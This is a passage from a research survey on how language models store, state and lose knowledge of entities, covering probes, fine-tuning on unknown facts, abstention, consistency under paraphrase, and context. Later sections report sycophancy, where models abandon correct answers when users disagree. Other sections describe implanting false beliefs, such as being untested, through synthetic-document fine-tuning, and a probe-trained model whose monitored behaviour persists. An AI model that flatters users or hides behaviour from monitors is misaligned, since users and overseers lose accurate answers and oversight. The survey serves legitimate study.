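For 30 degrees that is 87%. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88 to 98%, in every case more than expected from the angle, presumably because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes. The probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.03 on each of the eight models.

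However, AUROC only measures ranking, and the level of the scores was less stable. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models. KEEN's output is meant as a percentage of correct answers, so such a shift would matter even if the entities stayed in the same order.

Some fine-tuning also damages the ranking. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents about things that don't exist. Probes fitted beforehand then became worse at separating real from fictional entities. Their AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. A probe is least trustworthy when developers use its score as a training target. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*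 (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can then improve while the behaviour it was supposed to detect continues.

It is safest to retest the probe on questions that the fine-tuned model has answered. *No Answer Needed* suggests that this may not take many questions.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

When people write example answers for fine-tuning, they inevitably include facts that the model has never learned. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches a model to make things up. The standard experiment is now a piece of history, as it used Google's PaLM 2. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first sorted questions by how well the model could already answer them. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took the model's most probable answer and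 16 random samples. This gave four categories:

| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
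| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

"Unknown" here means that the model failed 170 times in a row. It may still have stored some of these facts without being able to recall them, which WikiProfile later found to be common in stronger models.

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. With further training it learned the rest, and accuracy fell. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% accuracy at the early stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. Its accuracy on highly known facts, which it had almost always answered correctly, fell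 from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A straight-line formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. Suppose half the examples are known and half unknown. When the model has learned 90% of the known ones and 10% of the unknown ones, *K* is 0.45 and *U* is 0.05, so the formula gives 39.8%. Once it has learned everything, both are 0.5 and accuracy is down to 36.4%.

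Stopping early or removing the unknown examples therefore avoids most of the harm. But removing everything except the highly known facts removes useful examples too. A model trained only on highly known facts reached 40.5% at its best, compared with 43.6% for one trained on "maybe known" facts, apparently because the "maybe known" facts trained it to recall facts it knew less well.

### Why new facts disturb old ones

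Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and looked for the cause. They fine-tuned on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested other facts that the model had known well. These are the results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Parts of the model that training could change | New facts learned | Old facts still answered correctly |
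|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the training data | – | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning on data that contained no new facts did no comparable harm. Training only the attention layers also largely avoided this harm, because the model learned the question-and-answer format but almost none of the new facts. It is a sensible option for a developer who wants to change a model's style or task without teaching it new facts.

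A developer who does want the new facts can use self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then continued training on both kinds of fact while penalising the model for drifting away from the copy's predictions:

loss = error on the training answers + λ × difference from the frozen copy's probabilities.

The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points without the penalty.

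Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the original loss happens because the model runs out of room for facts, or because it picks up a habit of answering regardless of what it knows. They invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on real facts fell by 39 points after the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, but by no more than 4 after a million facts about places with random identifiers. Neither explanation accounts for this difference, because the model learned the same number of facts and answered just as many questions in both cases.

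What differed was how closely the new names resembled real ones inside the model. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the realistic ones with random characters, and taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in accuracy on real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
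| Realistic, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

(Similarity is the average cosine similarity between hidden states.) They explain the pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory, in which each name's hidden state acts as a key to its answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" for every other key as well:

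change in the score of "Greece" for Milan ∝ strength of the update × overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan.

With enough such updates, "Greece" can overtake "Italy" as the answer for Milan. The account predicts which names will cause more forgetting, but not how much more. The random identifiers have well over half the similarity of the realistic names but cause only a fifth as much forgetting.

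It also doesn't settle whether the old facts are gone. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the interference may impair recall without erasing the facts, as Gottesman and Geva's patching results suggest. One way to check would be to ask the fine-tuned models WikiProfile's encoding questions about the facts they now get wrong.

### What a model learns from questions it can't answer

New facts in the training data can also change what a model does when it has no answer. The main evidence again comes from 2024. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the observation that a model can't work out the answer to an unfamiliar training question. It can still reduce its training error by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. This "blind guess" is the single distribution of answers *P* that minimises

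total error of *P* over all the unfamiliar training examples.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions arranged so that the correct option was always B or C when the question was unfamiliar to the model. On new questions it knew little about, the model moved towards choosing B half the time and C the other half.

The same thing happened with "I don't know". Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the model on TriviaQA, with these training answers:

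| Version | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | Result on new unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | Correct answer | Mostly made-up answers |
| 2 | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
| 3 | "I don't know" for a random selection, otherwise the correct answer | Same as for familiar questions | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

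The second and third versions were trained on equally many examples of "I don't know", but only the second learned to use it where its knowledge was limited. So the number of abstentions in the training data matters less than where they occur. The first version's training answers were all true and would look ideal to a person checking the data, but they taught the model to present guesses as answers.

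With reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether the model guesses or abstains by default. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 for abstaining, guessing never scored worse than abstaining, and the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0, answering had the higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, by the same reasoning as Kalai and colleagues' penalties. The model then increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions.

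Labelling the right examples is harder than it sounds. Cheang and colleagues later found that such training works much better on names a model hardly knows than on its false associations with well-known people.

### Losing the habit of abstaining, and getting it back

Many developers fine-tune a chat model that already abstains fairly well for a specialised task in which every training question has an answer. On Kang and colleagues' account, this should weaken the model's tendency to abstain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, the model became much more likely to answer questions that have no answer.

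They argue that the model still distinguishes what it can answer from what it can't, and has lost only the ability to express this. Probes trained on the original model's hidden states could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned model, which supports this view. About 60 steps of training on examples of "I don't know" also largely restored its honesty score, and relearning would presumably have taken longer if fine-tuning had destroyed the distinction.

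The second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can relearn to abstain without relearning when to. Shi and colleagues' main score is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything gets an F1 of 67%. Their other score avoids this problem by subtracting the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. These are averages over five test sets:

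| Version of the model | F1 | Difference in refusal rates | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 52.0% | 31.1 points | 30.7% |
| Then trained on "I don't know" examples | 70.6% | 33.4 points | 27.1% |
| Repaired with Shi and colleagues' own method | 72.8% | 42.6 points | 30.3% |

Training on "I don't know" raised F1 by nearly 19 points but increased the difference in refusal rates between the two kinds of question by only about 2 points. Most of the F1 gain must therefore have come from refusing more questions of both kinds.

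Their own method does better. It looks for neurons that matter for abstaining but not for the new task, and gives each one a priority of

importance for honesty × log(importance for honesty / importance for the task).

In the layers that fine-tuning changed most, the repair restores the highest-ranked neurons to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusts them to work with the neurons it left alone. It needs only 256 examples and about four minutes on one GPU.

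It is less clear that these particular neurons control honesty. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, restoring them without the final adjustment raised the difference in refusal rates by only 2 points. With the adjustment, restoring a random set of neurons achieved nearly half of the full method's gain. But in a model fine-tuned on medical questions, restoring the chosen neurons without the adjustment achieved more than half of the gain.

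Another limitation is that many of the test questions contain false premises or invented concepts, so a probe may separate them from ordinary questions by their wording. A harder question is whether a fine-tuned model still distinguishes real people it knows well from those it hardly knows. KEEN's stable scores suggest that it may.

### How deeply can a model hold a false fact?

Safety researchers also use fine-tuning to put false facts into a model, so they can study how it would behave if it believed, for example, that nobody was testing it. This could complicate estimates of entity knowledge, because a false fact might look the same inside the model as a true one.

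*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how deeply Llama 3.3 70B would believe 24 false facts. It calls a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally like a true statement. One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that believed this deeply would apply it when writing software for a smart oven, and would assume hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

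The most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. Another language model writes tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take the false fact for granted. The target model is then trained on these, mixed with ordinary web pages. Models trained this way used most of the false facts in indirectly related tasks, and usually kept asserting them through four rounds of argument with a model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B. Its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but its answer was still the false figure, 450°F.

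Stating the false fact in the prompt also changed the model's answers to related questions, but the effect often disappeared when the model was challenged. Editing the specific weights thought to store a fact worked poorly throughout.

Plausible false claims were much easier to implant. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. An invented news event was easier to implant, especially if it was dated after the model's original training ended, because nothing the model had learned contradicted it.

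Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes trained on unrelated true and false statements. For most of the implanted facts, the probes classified the false version as true and the true version as false. In a harder test, they put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false facts, but none of the invented events from after the model's training and only two of the five invented events from before it.

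This fits Cheang and colleagues' view that hidden states show what a model recalls, not whether it is true. It also means KEEN's estimate for an entity might well rise after fine-tuning on convincing falsehoods about it, even as the model's accuracy fell. Running KEEN's 20-entity experiment with false paragraphs would test this.

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can also reveal implanted facts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow set of false documents biases a model's activations towards the documents' subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text, as Slocum and colleagues did, weakens these traces.

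Teaching a model a new false fact normally requires a separate fine-tuning run. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to accept any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the model treated the marked fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time. The original model did so 9% of the time and usually mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. When challenged directly, however, the fine-tuned model gave up such facts more readily than models trained on one fact each.

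### When invented names start to look real

Implanting falsehoods has a side effect that matters for abstention. The documents often describe invented companies and people, and Nutter and colleagues found that models trained on them start to treat other invented things as real, which they call reality drift. After such training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%.

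To measure the drift, they asked models to complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compared the probability of "real" for real and invented names. They also measured the same difference with truth probes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of documents:

| Version | Real minus invented, stated | Real minus invented, probe |
|---|---|---|
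| Original chat model | 87.4 points | 30.0 points |
| Chat model trained on the documents | 31.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Grafted model | 69.7 points | 18.6 points |

Both measures fell by about two thirds, so the damage goes beyond what the model says. The measure based on stated answers fell because the model became much more likely to call invented things real, while the probe measure fell mainly because real things looked less real. Sutradhar and Roger found that their single-fact models also became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, while their model trained on thousands of marked facts kept most of that ability.

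This is much less reassuring than Shi and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning leaves the model's internal distinctions alone. The training data probably explain the difference. HotpotQA's questions are about real things, while these documents repeatedly describe invented things as if they existed, which is close to training a model to ignore unfamiliarity. When the documents were instead about five ordinary false facts, the stated separation in Qwen3-14B fell only from 87 to 67 points.

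The grafted model in the table comes from Nutter and colleagues' remedy. They train on the documents *before* the model learns to act as an assistant, record how the weights change, and add the same change to the finished chat model:

grafted weights = chat model's weights + change learned by the base model.

The graft made the model accept the invented things in the documents as fully as direct training did, with much less effect on other names. In a further experiment, a base model was trained on the documents before it was taught to be an assistant. It accepted the invented things in the documents, but rated unrelated invented names only 5 points more likely to be real than a comparison model did.

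## Does stated knowledge hold when the prompt changes?

A new prompt can change a model's answer without changing its parameters, because the model computes new hidden states for each prompt. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, which is why it can damage a stored fact.

Rewording a question gives the model different cues for recalling the same fact, as WikiProfile's reversed questions do. Adding context puts other statements before the question, and attention can carry information from them into the answer. Challenging an answer, such as by suggesting another, may lead a model to agree with the user regardless of what it has stored. A changed answer in any of these cases is evidence about recall, or about what the model states under pressure, but it doesn't show that the model no longer stores the fact.

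### The same question in other words

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early test with 328 fill-in-the-blank paraphrases covering 38 relations. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, even if that answer is wrong. All the models tested did poorly, though results varied a lot between relations. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) describes an improved version, which keeps only relations with one correct answer and has models choose from a fixed set.

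In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models using free-form answers. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and filters removed any paraphrases that stayed too close to the original wording or changed its meaning. The researchers turned off random sampling, so chance variation between runs can't explain the results.

Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the questions right with the original wording, and 38.4% when the researchers took the most common result across all wordings. But the original result differed from the most common one for 13.9% of the questions, and for 29.7% the wordings produced a mixture of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing,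 if their tests compared averages.

Phrasing can also affect whether a model abstains. Qwen3-1.7B got only about 1% of SimpleQA questions right, yet its results were mixed for 47% of the questions, so most of those mixtures must combine wrong answers with abstentions. This is a problem for any test of hedging that asks each question once.

Faghih and colleagues propose two scores to bound what a model knows:

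best case = questions answered correctly in at least one wording / all questions,

reliable = questions answered correctly in every wording / all questions.

In some cases, the best-case score was about 30 points above accuracy on the original wording. The paper interprets this gap as knowledge the model has but fails to retrieve, though some of the gap is probably due to luck.

They also had seven models paraphrase each question themselves before answering. On SimpleQA, six of the models then gave more correct answers but also abstained less. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. For that model, paraphrasing reduced abstention more than it improved recall.

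Rewording a multiple-choice question can also change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models chose at least two different options across paraphrases of the same question in 15 to 30% of cases.

### Asking without a worded question

If the wording distorts the estimate, one solution is to remove it. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, give the model a list of names and answers, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer that the numbers are birth years and continue with 1879. For a subject *x*, the input is

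*x*₁ *y*₁ *x*₂ *y*₂ … *x*ₙ *y*ₙ *x*,

where each *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the subject and object of another fact with the same relation. The main experiments used 50 such pairs. To score a fact, the researchers compared the probability of the right object with those of 99 other objects of the same relation. The model counts as knowing the fact if the right one comes first, which a random guess would achieve 1% of the time.

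They avoid words partly because a prompt can give away part of the answer. In earlier work by others, "*x* is elected *y*" retrieved people's positions better than "*x* has the position of *y*", but "elected" also rules out posts such as professor.

The list of examples has to be long enough to show which fact is being asked for. After the single example "Albert Einstein 1879", Llama 2 7B continued "Peter Grünberg" with 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. After four correct examples, it gave his birth year, 1939. When most of the birth years in the list were wrong, it gave 2007 again. Wrong examples did not have this effect when the prompt included the words "was born in", since the model could then infer the question from that phrase.

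A larger experiment with Mistral-7B showed the same weakness. Replacing 40 of 200 examples with invented people hardly affected the probabilities of the other answers, but putting false birth years in those 40 examples instead lowered the probabilities sharply. The method therefore needs a list free of errors, though the list can include facts the model doesn't know.

Across four models and 12 relations, the lists retrieved 61% of facts when the models generated answers freely, compared with 45% for prompts written by people and 32% for prompts found automatically. When the models only had to rank the 100 options, the figures were 78%, 71% and 50%. The lists' advantage over human-written prompts shrank from 16 points to 7, which suggests that much of it came from showing the models what form the answer should take.

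Wu and colleagues then compared 49 open models on 20,000 facts. The versions trained to follow instructions nearly always scored lower than the base models they came from, and they conclude that this training reduces the knowledge one can extract. But the trained versions may just be worse at continuing a bare list, and the method can't separate the two explanations.

The lists can't test hedging, because they give the model no opportunity to hedge. They also test a narrower ability than answering a question. A model that continues "France Paris Spain Madrid Germany" with "Berlin" has correctly related Berlin to Germany, but as Wu and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that it knows the relation is called "capital".

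### Asking in another language

The wording of a question can interfere with a probe too, as the tests on cities and athletes showed. Brzezinka also changed the question's language, from "Kim jest X?" to "Who is X?", but kept the Polish names. For six Bielik and Gemma-4 models, Brzezinka trained a familiarity probe on hidden states from questions in one language and tested it on those from the other. On the same entities, the probe kept 96 to 101% of its within-language AUROC for separating famous from invented names, and 92 to 100% for separating famous from obscure ones.

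This test is easy in one respect, because every name in it was also in the probe's training data. On names that were not in the training data, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept 74 to 93%.

Those percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 within one language kept 74% of it, its AUROC would fall to 0.70, and it would lose more than half of its advantage over guessing.

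Gemma-4 separated the Polish names equally well or slightly worse when the questions were in English instead of Polish, so its weaker results on these entities probably don't come from trouble understanding Polish questions. The experiment used one template per language, so it can't fully distinguish the effect of the language from that of the template. It also measured hidden states rather than answers, so a stable familiarity score doesn't guarantee that the model states the same facts in both languages.

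### Other statements in the prompt

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how easily context sways a model's answers about each entity. For each of 122 relations, they put 600 short statements, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", before questions about 50 real and 50 invented entities. An entity's susceptibility is

entropy of the answers pooled over all contexts − average entropy of the answers within one context.

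If a model answers "Ljubljana" whatever the context, both terms are zero, and so is the susceptibility. If it instead repeats the city named in the context, and four cities are named equally often, the pooled answers have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The answer to any given context never varies, so the second term is zero and the susceptibility is about 1.39.

For Pythia 6.9B, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and in 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell weakly as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text (rank correlation −0.23). It varied widely among rarely mentioned pairs but was seldom high among frequently mentioned ones. The difference between real and invented entities generally grew with model size, and the smallest Pythia model showed none. Models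 therefore seem somewhat less easily misled by context about entities they are familiar with, though these are all base models from 2023.

### P-StaT: does it matter how familiar the context is?

Du and colleagues varied the familiarity of the entity in the question. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) instead kept the questions the same and varied the familiarity of the other claims. Its method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), treats some claims with no real-world truth value as true and checks how many real truths a model then stops accepting.

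They tested 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. The statements about cities show the four types:

- **True:** Surat is in India.
- **False:** Palembang is in the Dominican Republic.
- **Fictional:** Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean.
- **Synthetic:** Norminsk is in Jamoates.

Bikini Bottom is from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, so a model has probably read about it. A program generated the synthetic names by imitating common pairs of letters, and the researchers removed any that already existed. One set imitates the spelling of the true and false statements, and another imitates that of the fictional ones. To check familiarity, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the key words of each statement. On average, the synthetic statements were the least familiar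 by this measure.

The main result is the retraction rate:

retraction rate = true statements accepted before the change but not after / true statements accepted before.

In the *prompting version*, the researchers place 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a true one and ask the model whether that last statement is "true", "false" or "neither true nor false". They count a retraction if the model answers "true" without the added statements but gives either of the other two answers with them.

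Synthetic statements generally caused more retractions than fictional ones. For cities, the median retraction rates across models were 51% and 53% for the two synthetic sets, 27% for the fictional set, and 17% for statements that are true within their fictional worlds. For word definitions, the rates were 49% and 67% for the synthetic sets, and 34% and 29% for the fictional ones. The difference was smaller for medical statements. The pattern was similar with only 20 or 50 statements. It was also similar when the comparison prompt already contained true statements, so the presence of extra text alone doesn't explain it.

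The *probing version* changes the probe's training labels instead of the model's prompt. The researchers train a linear probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrain it with the fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true. A retraction is a true statement that the first probe accepts and the retrained one rejects. For cities, the original probes accepted 12,391 true statements across the 21 models. After retraining with the synthetic statements spelled like real ones, the probes rejected 97 of these, a retraction rate of 0.8%.

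The published counts give these rates for all three topics. The control uses random vectors with the same general statistics as real hidden states.

| Topic | Synthetic, spelled like real names | Synthetic, spelled like fictional names | Fictional | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.8% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Medical | 3.0% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Words | 5.1% | 5.7% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

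The table gives little support to Dies and colleagues' view that the two versions broadly align. For cities, the fictional statements caused more retractions than the synthetic ones. For medical statements, random vectors caused as many retractions as synthetic claims, so unfamiliar meaning can't explain the difference.

### Do the probe and the prompt measure the same thing?

The probing and prompting versions use the same formula. In the probing version, the hidden states of the true statements stay unchanged and only the researchers' classifier changes. The retraction rate then reflects where the hidden states of the added statements lie relative to those of the true ones. A prompt changes the hidden states themselves, and with them the model's answer, so only the prompting version tests whether stated knowledge holds.

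The probing result also depends on which probe is used. With a simpler probe, based on the averages of the true and false groups, the random control produced retraction rates from about 30% to nearly 100%. Dies and colleagues attribute this range to the probe's sensitivity to those averages, not to instability in the models. That explanation is reasonable, but the same caution should apply to differences of a percentage point or two in the table.

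Neither version shows that unfamiliarity *causes* retractions. The developers of most of these models haven't published the training text, so Dies and colleagues had to infer what it contained. Fictional and synthetic claims also differ in ways other than familiarity. The fictional examples for cities and words contain something real, such as the Pacific Ocean or "a type of berry", while the synthetic ones contain only invented terms, as in "Dostab is a scencer". The fictional medical example invents both the drug and the disease, and medical statements showed a weaker difference in the prompting version. The amount of recognisable content might therefore matter more than whether the claim appeared in the training text.

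A model may also take 100 claims about non-existent places as a sign that the task is about an invented world, in which case "neither" would be a reasonable answer to a true statement. Reporting how many retractions went to "neither" and how many to "false" would help distinguish this from a real loss of confidence in the fact.

To test whether the synthetic claims are disruptive because they are unfamiliar, one could fine-tune a model on half of them, much as Kaplan and colleagues taught models about invented places. If unfamiliarity is the cause, that half should become less disruptive than the other.

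The study's findings about which truths the models retracted are more tentative. It used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to look for common themes in those truths, and rare or obscure concepts such as "ptomaine" and "nard" came up for 15 of the 21 models. This fits the idea that models most easily retract the facts they know least well, but it doesn't measure how much more often they retract those facts than others.

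### Challenging a correct answer

Models often defer to users who disagree with them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question once by itself and once with a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X." Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong when the suggestion was added.

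The rate averaged 12% on the easiest questions, which all three reference models had answered correctly, and 44% on the hardest, which none of them had answered correctly. It was also higher for questions about people (24%), the arts (25%) and sport (26%) than for geography (15%) or history (13%). The first three topics contain more hard questions, but their rates were also higher at the same level of difficulty. Among the easiest questions, the rates were 13 to 16% for people, arts and sport, and 9 to 11% for geography, history, science and culture.

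Seo and colleagues suggest that models hold facts about specific people, works and events less firmly. The wrong suggestions may also have been more plausible for these topics, because another person's name is usually a plausible wrong answer. The study did not control for how closely each suggestion resembled the right answer.

The 44% probably overstates how much knowledge the models gave up. A correct answer to a question that all three reference models missed is more likely to be a lucky guess, and Faghih and colleagues found that many answers change after a neutral rewording. Subtracting the share of correct answers that a neutral rewording also changes would isolate the effect of disagreement.

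Some wrong suggestions were also partly right. When asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, models often switched between "snake", "reptile" and "viper", which differ mainly in their level of detail.

Phrasing the suggestion as "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Accuracy fell even on questions that the models could normally answer. Users' claims to be experts made little difference. Larger models were better at keeping correct answers, but no better at correcting wrong ones when the user suggested another wrong answer.

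A model that knows little about a local musician has good reason to accept a user's correction. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore separates "true sycophancy", where a model abandons a correct answer, from "uninformed deference", where it had no correct answer to begin with. For the GPT model, true sycophancy made up 17 to 19% of trials and uninformed deference 14 to 15%. Repeatedly challenging the answer was the least effective form of pressure on all three models tested.

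In that study, Qwen's true sycophancy was concentrated in English, the language in which it was most competent. But the figures are shares of all trials, and a model can only abandon a correct answer where it has one, so they don't show that knowledge made Qwen easier to sway. Seo and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the number of correct answers. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models gave way more often when their original answer was wrong, the more expected pattern, though they also abandoned some correct answers.

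### Are facts about obscure entities easier to dislodge?

The results of Du and colleagues suggest that context sways answers about rarely mentioned entities somewhat more easily, but their measure counts any change in a model's answers, whether or not the original answer was right. *Illusions of Confidence* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with facts that a model answered correctly every time. Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when misleading material came first. In one example, it correctly named Marcelo Viana as a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, then changed its answer after several other speakers in the prompt named Jacob Palis.

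They then asked whether a fact is safer when the model also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. For a question with *m* related questions, their score is

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*),

where *p* is the share of correct answers to the main question and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for the related ones. If a model always gets the main answer right but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √0.36, or 0.6. As written, the score falls to zero if the model always misses even one related question.

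In milder tests on four models, the prompt included a wrong answer or misleading discussion from another speaker. Accuracy fell by 23 to 29 points for roughly the third of facts with the lowest scores, and by 11 to 19 points for those with the highest. All these facts had looked equally secure when the researchers simply repeated the question. The faithfulness test of Yona, Aharoni and Geva also estimates a model's confidence by repeating the question, so it may miss such differences.

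The score is close to an entity-knowledge estimate, but it concerns the entity in the answer rather than the one in the question. A similar experiment could use KEEN's score for the entity in the question, again including only facts that the model always gets right, to exclude answers that were never stable. This would show whether the model's answers change more easily when it knows little about that entity.

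Asking the models to reconsider their answers usually recovered some of the lost accuracy. For Qwen3-30B's low-scoring facts, this reduced the drop in accuracy from 29 to 16 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped less reliably and made some models more vulnerable.

These accuracy figures exclude abstentions, which matters for the version of Qwen3 trained to think. Unlike the other three models, it abstained selectively on the low-scoring facts when the prompt misled it. In this test, at least, its abstentions varied with how much it knew about things related to a fact, even though it had answered the question itself correctly every time.
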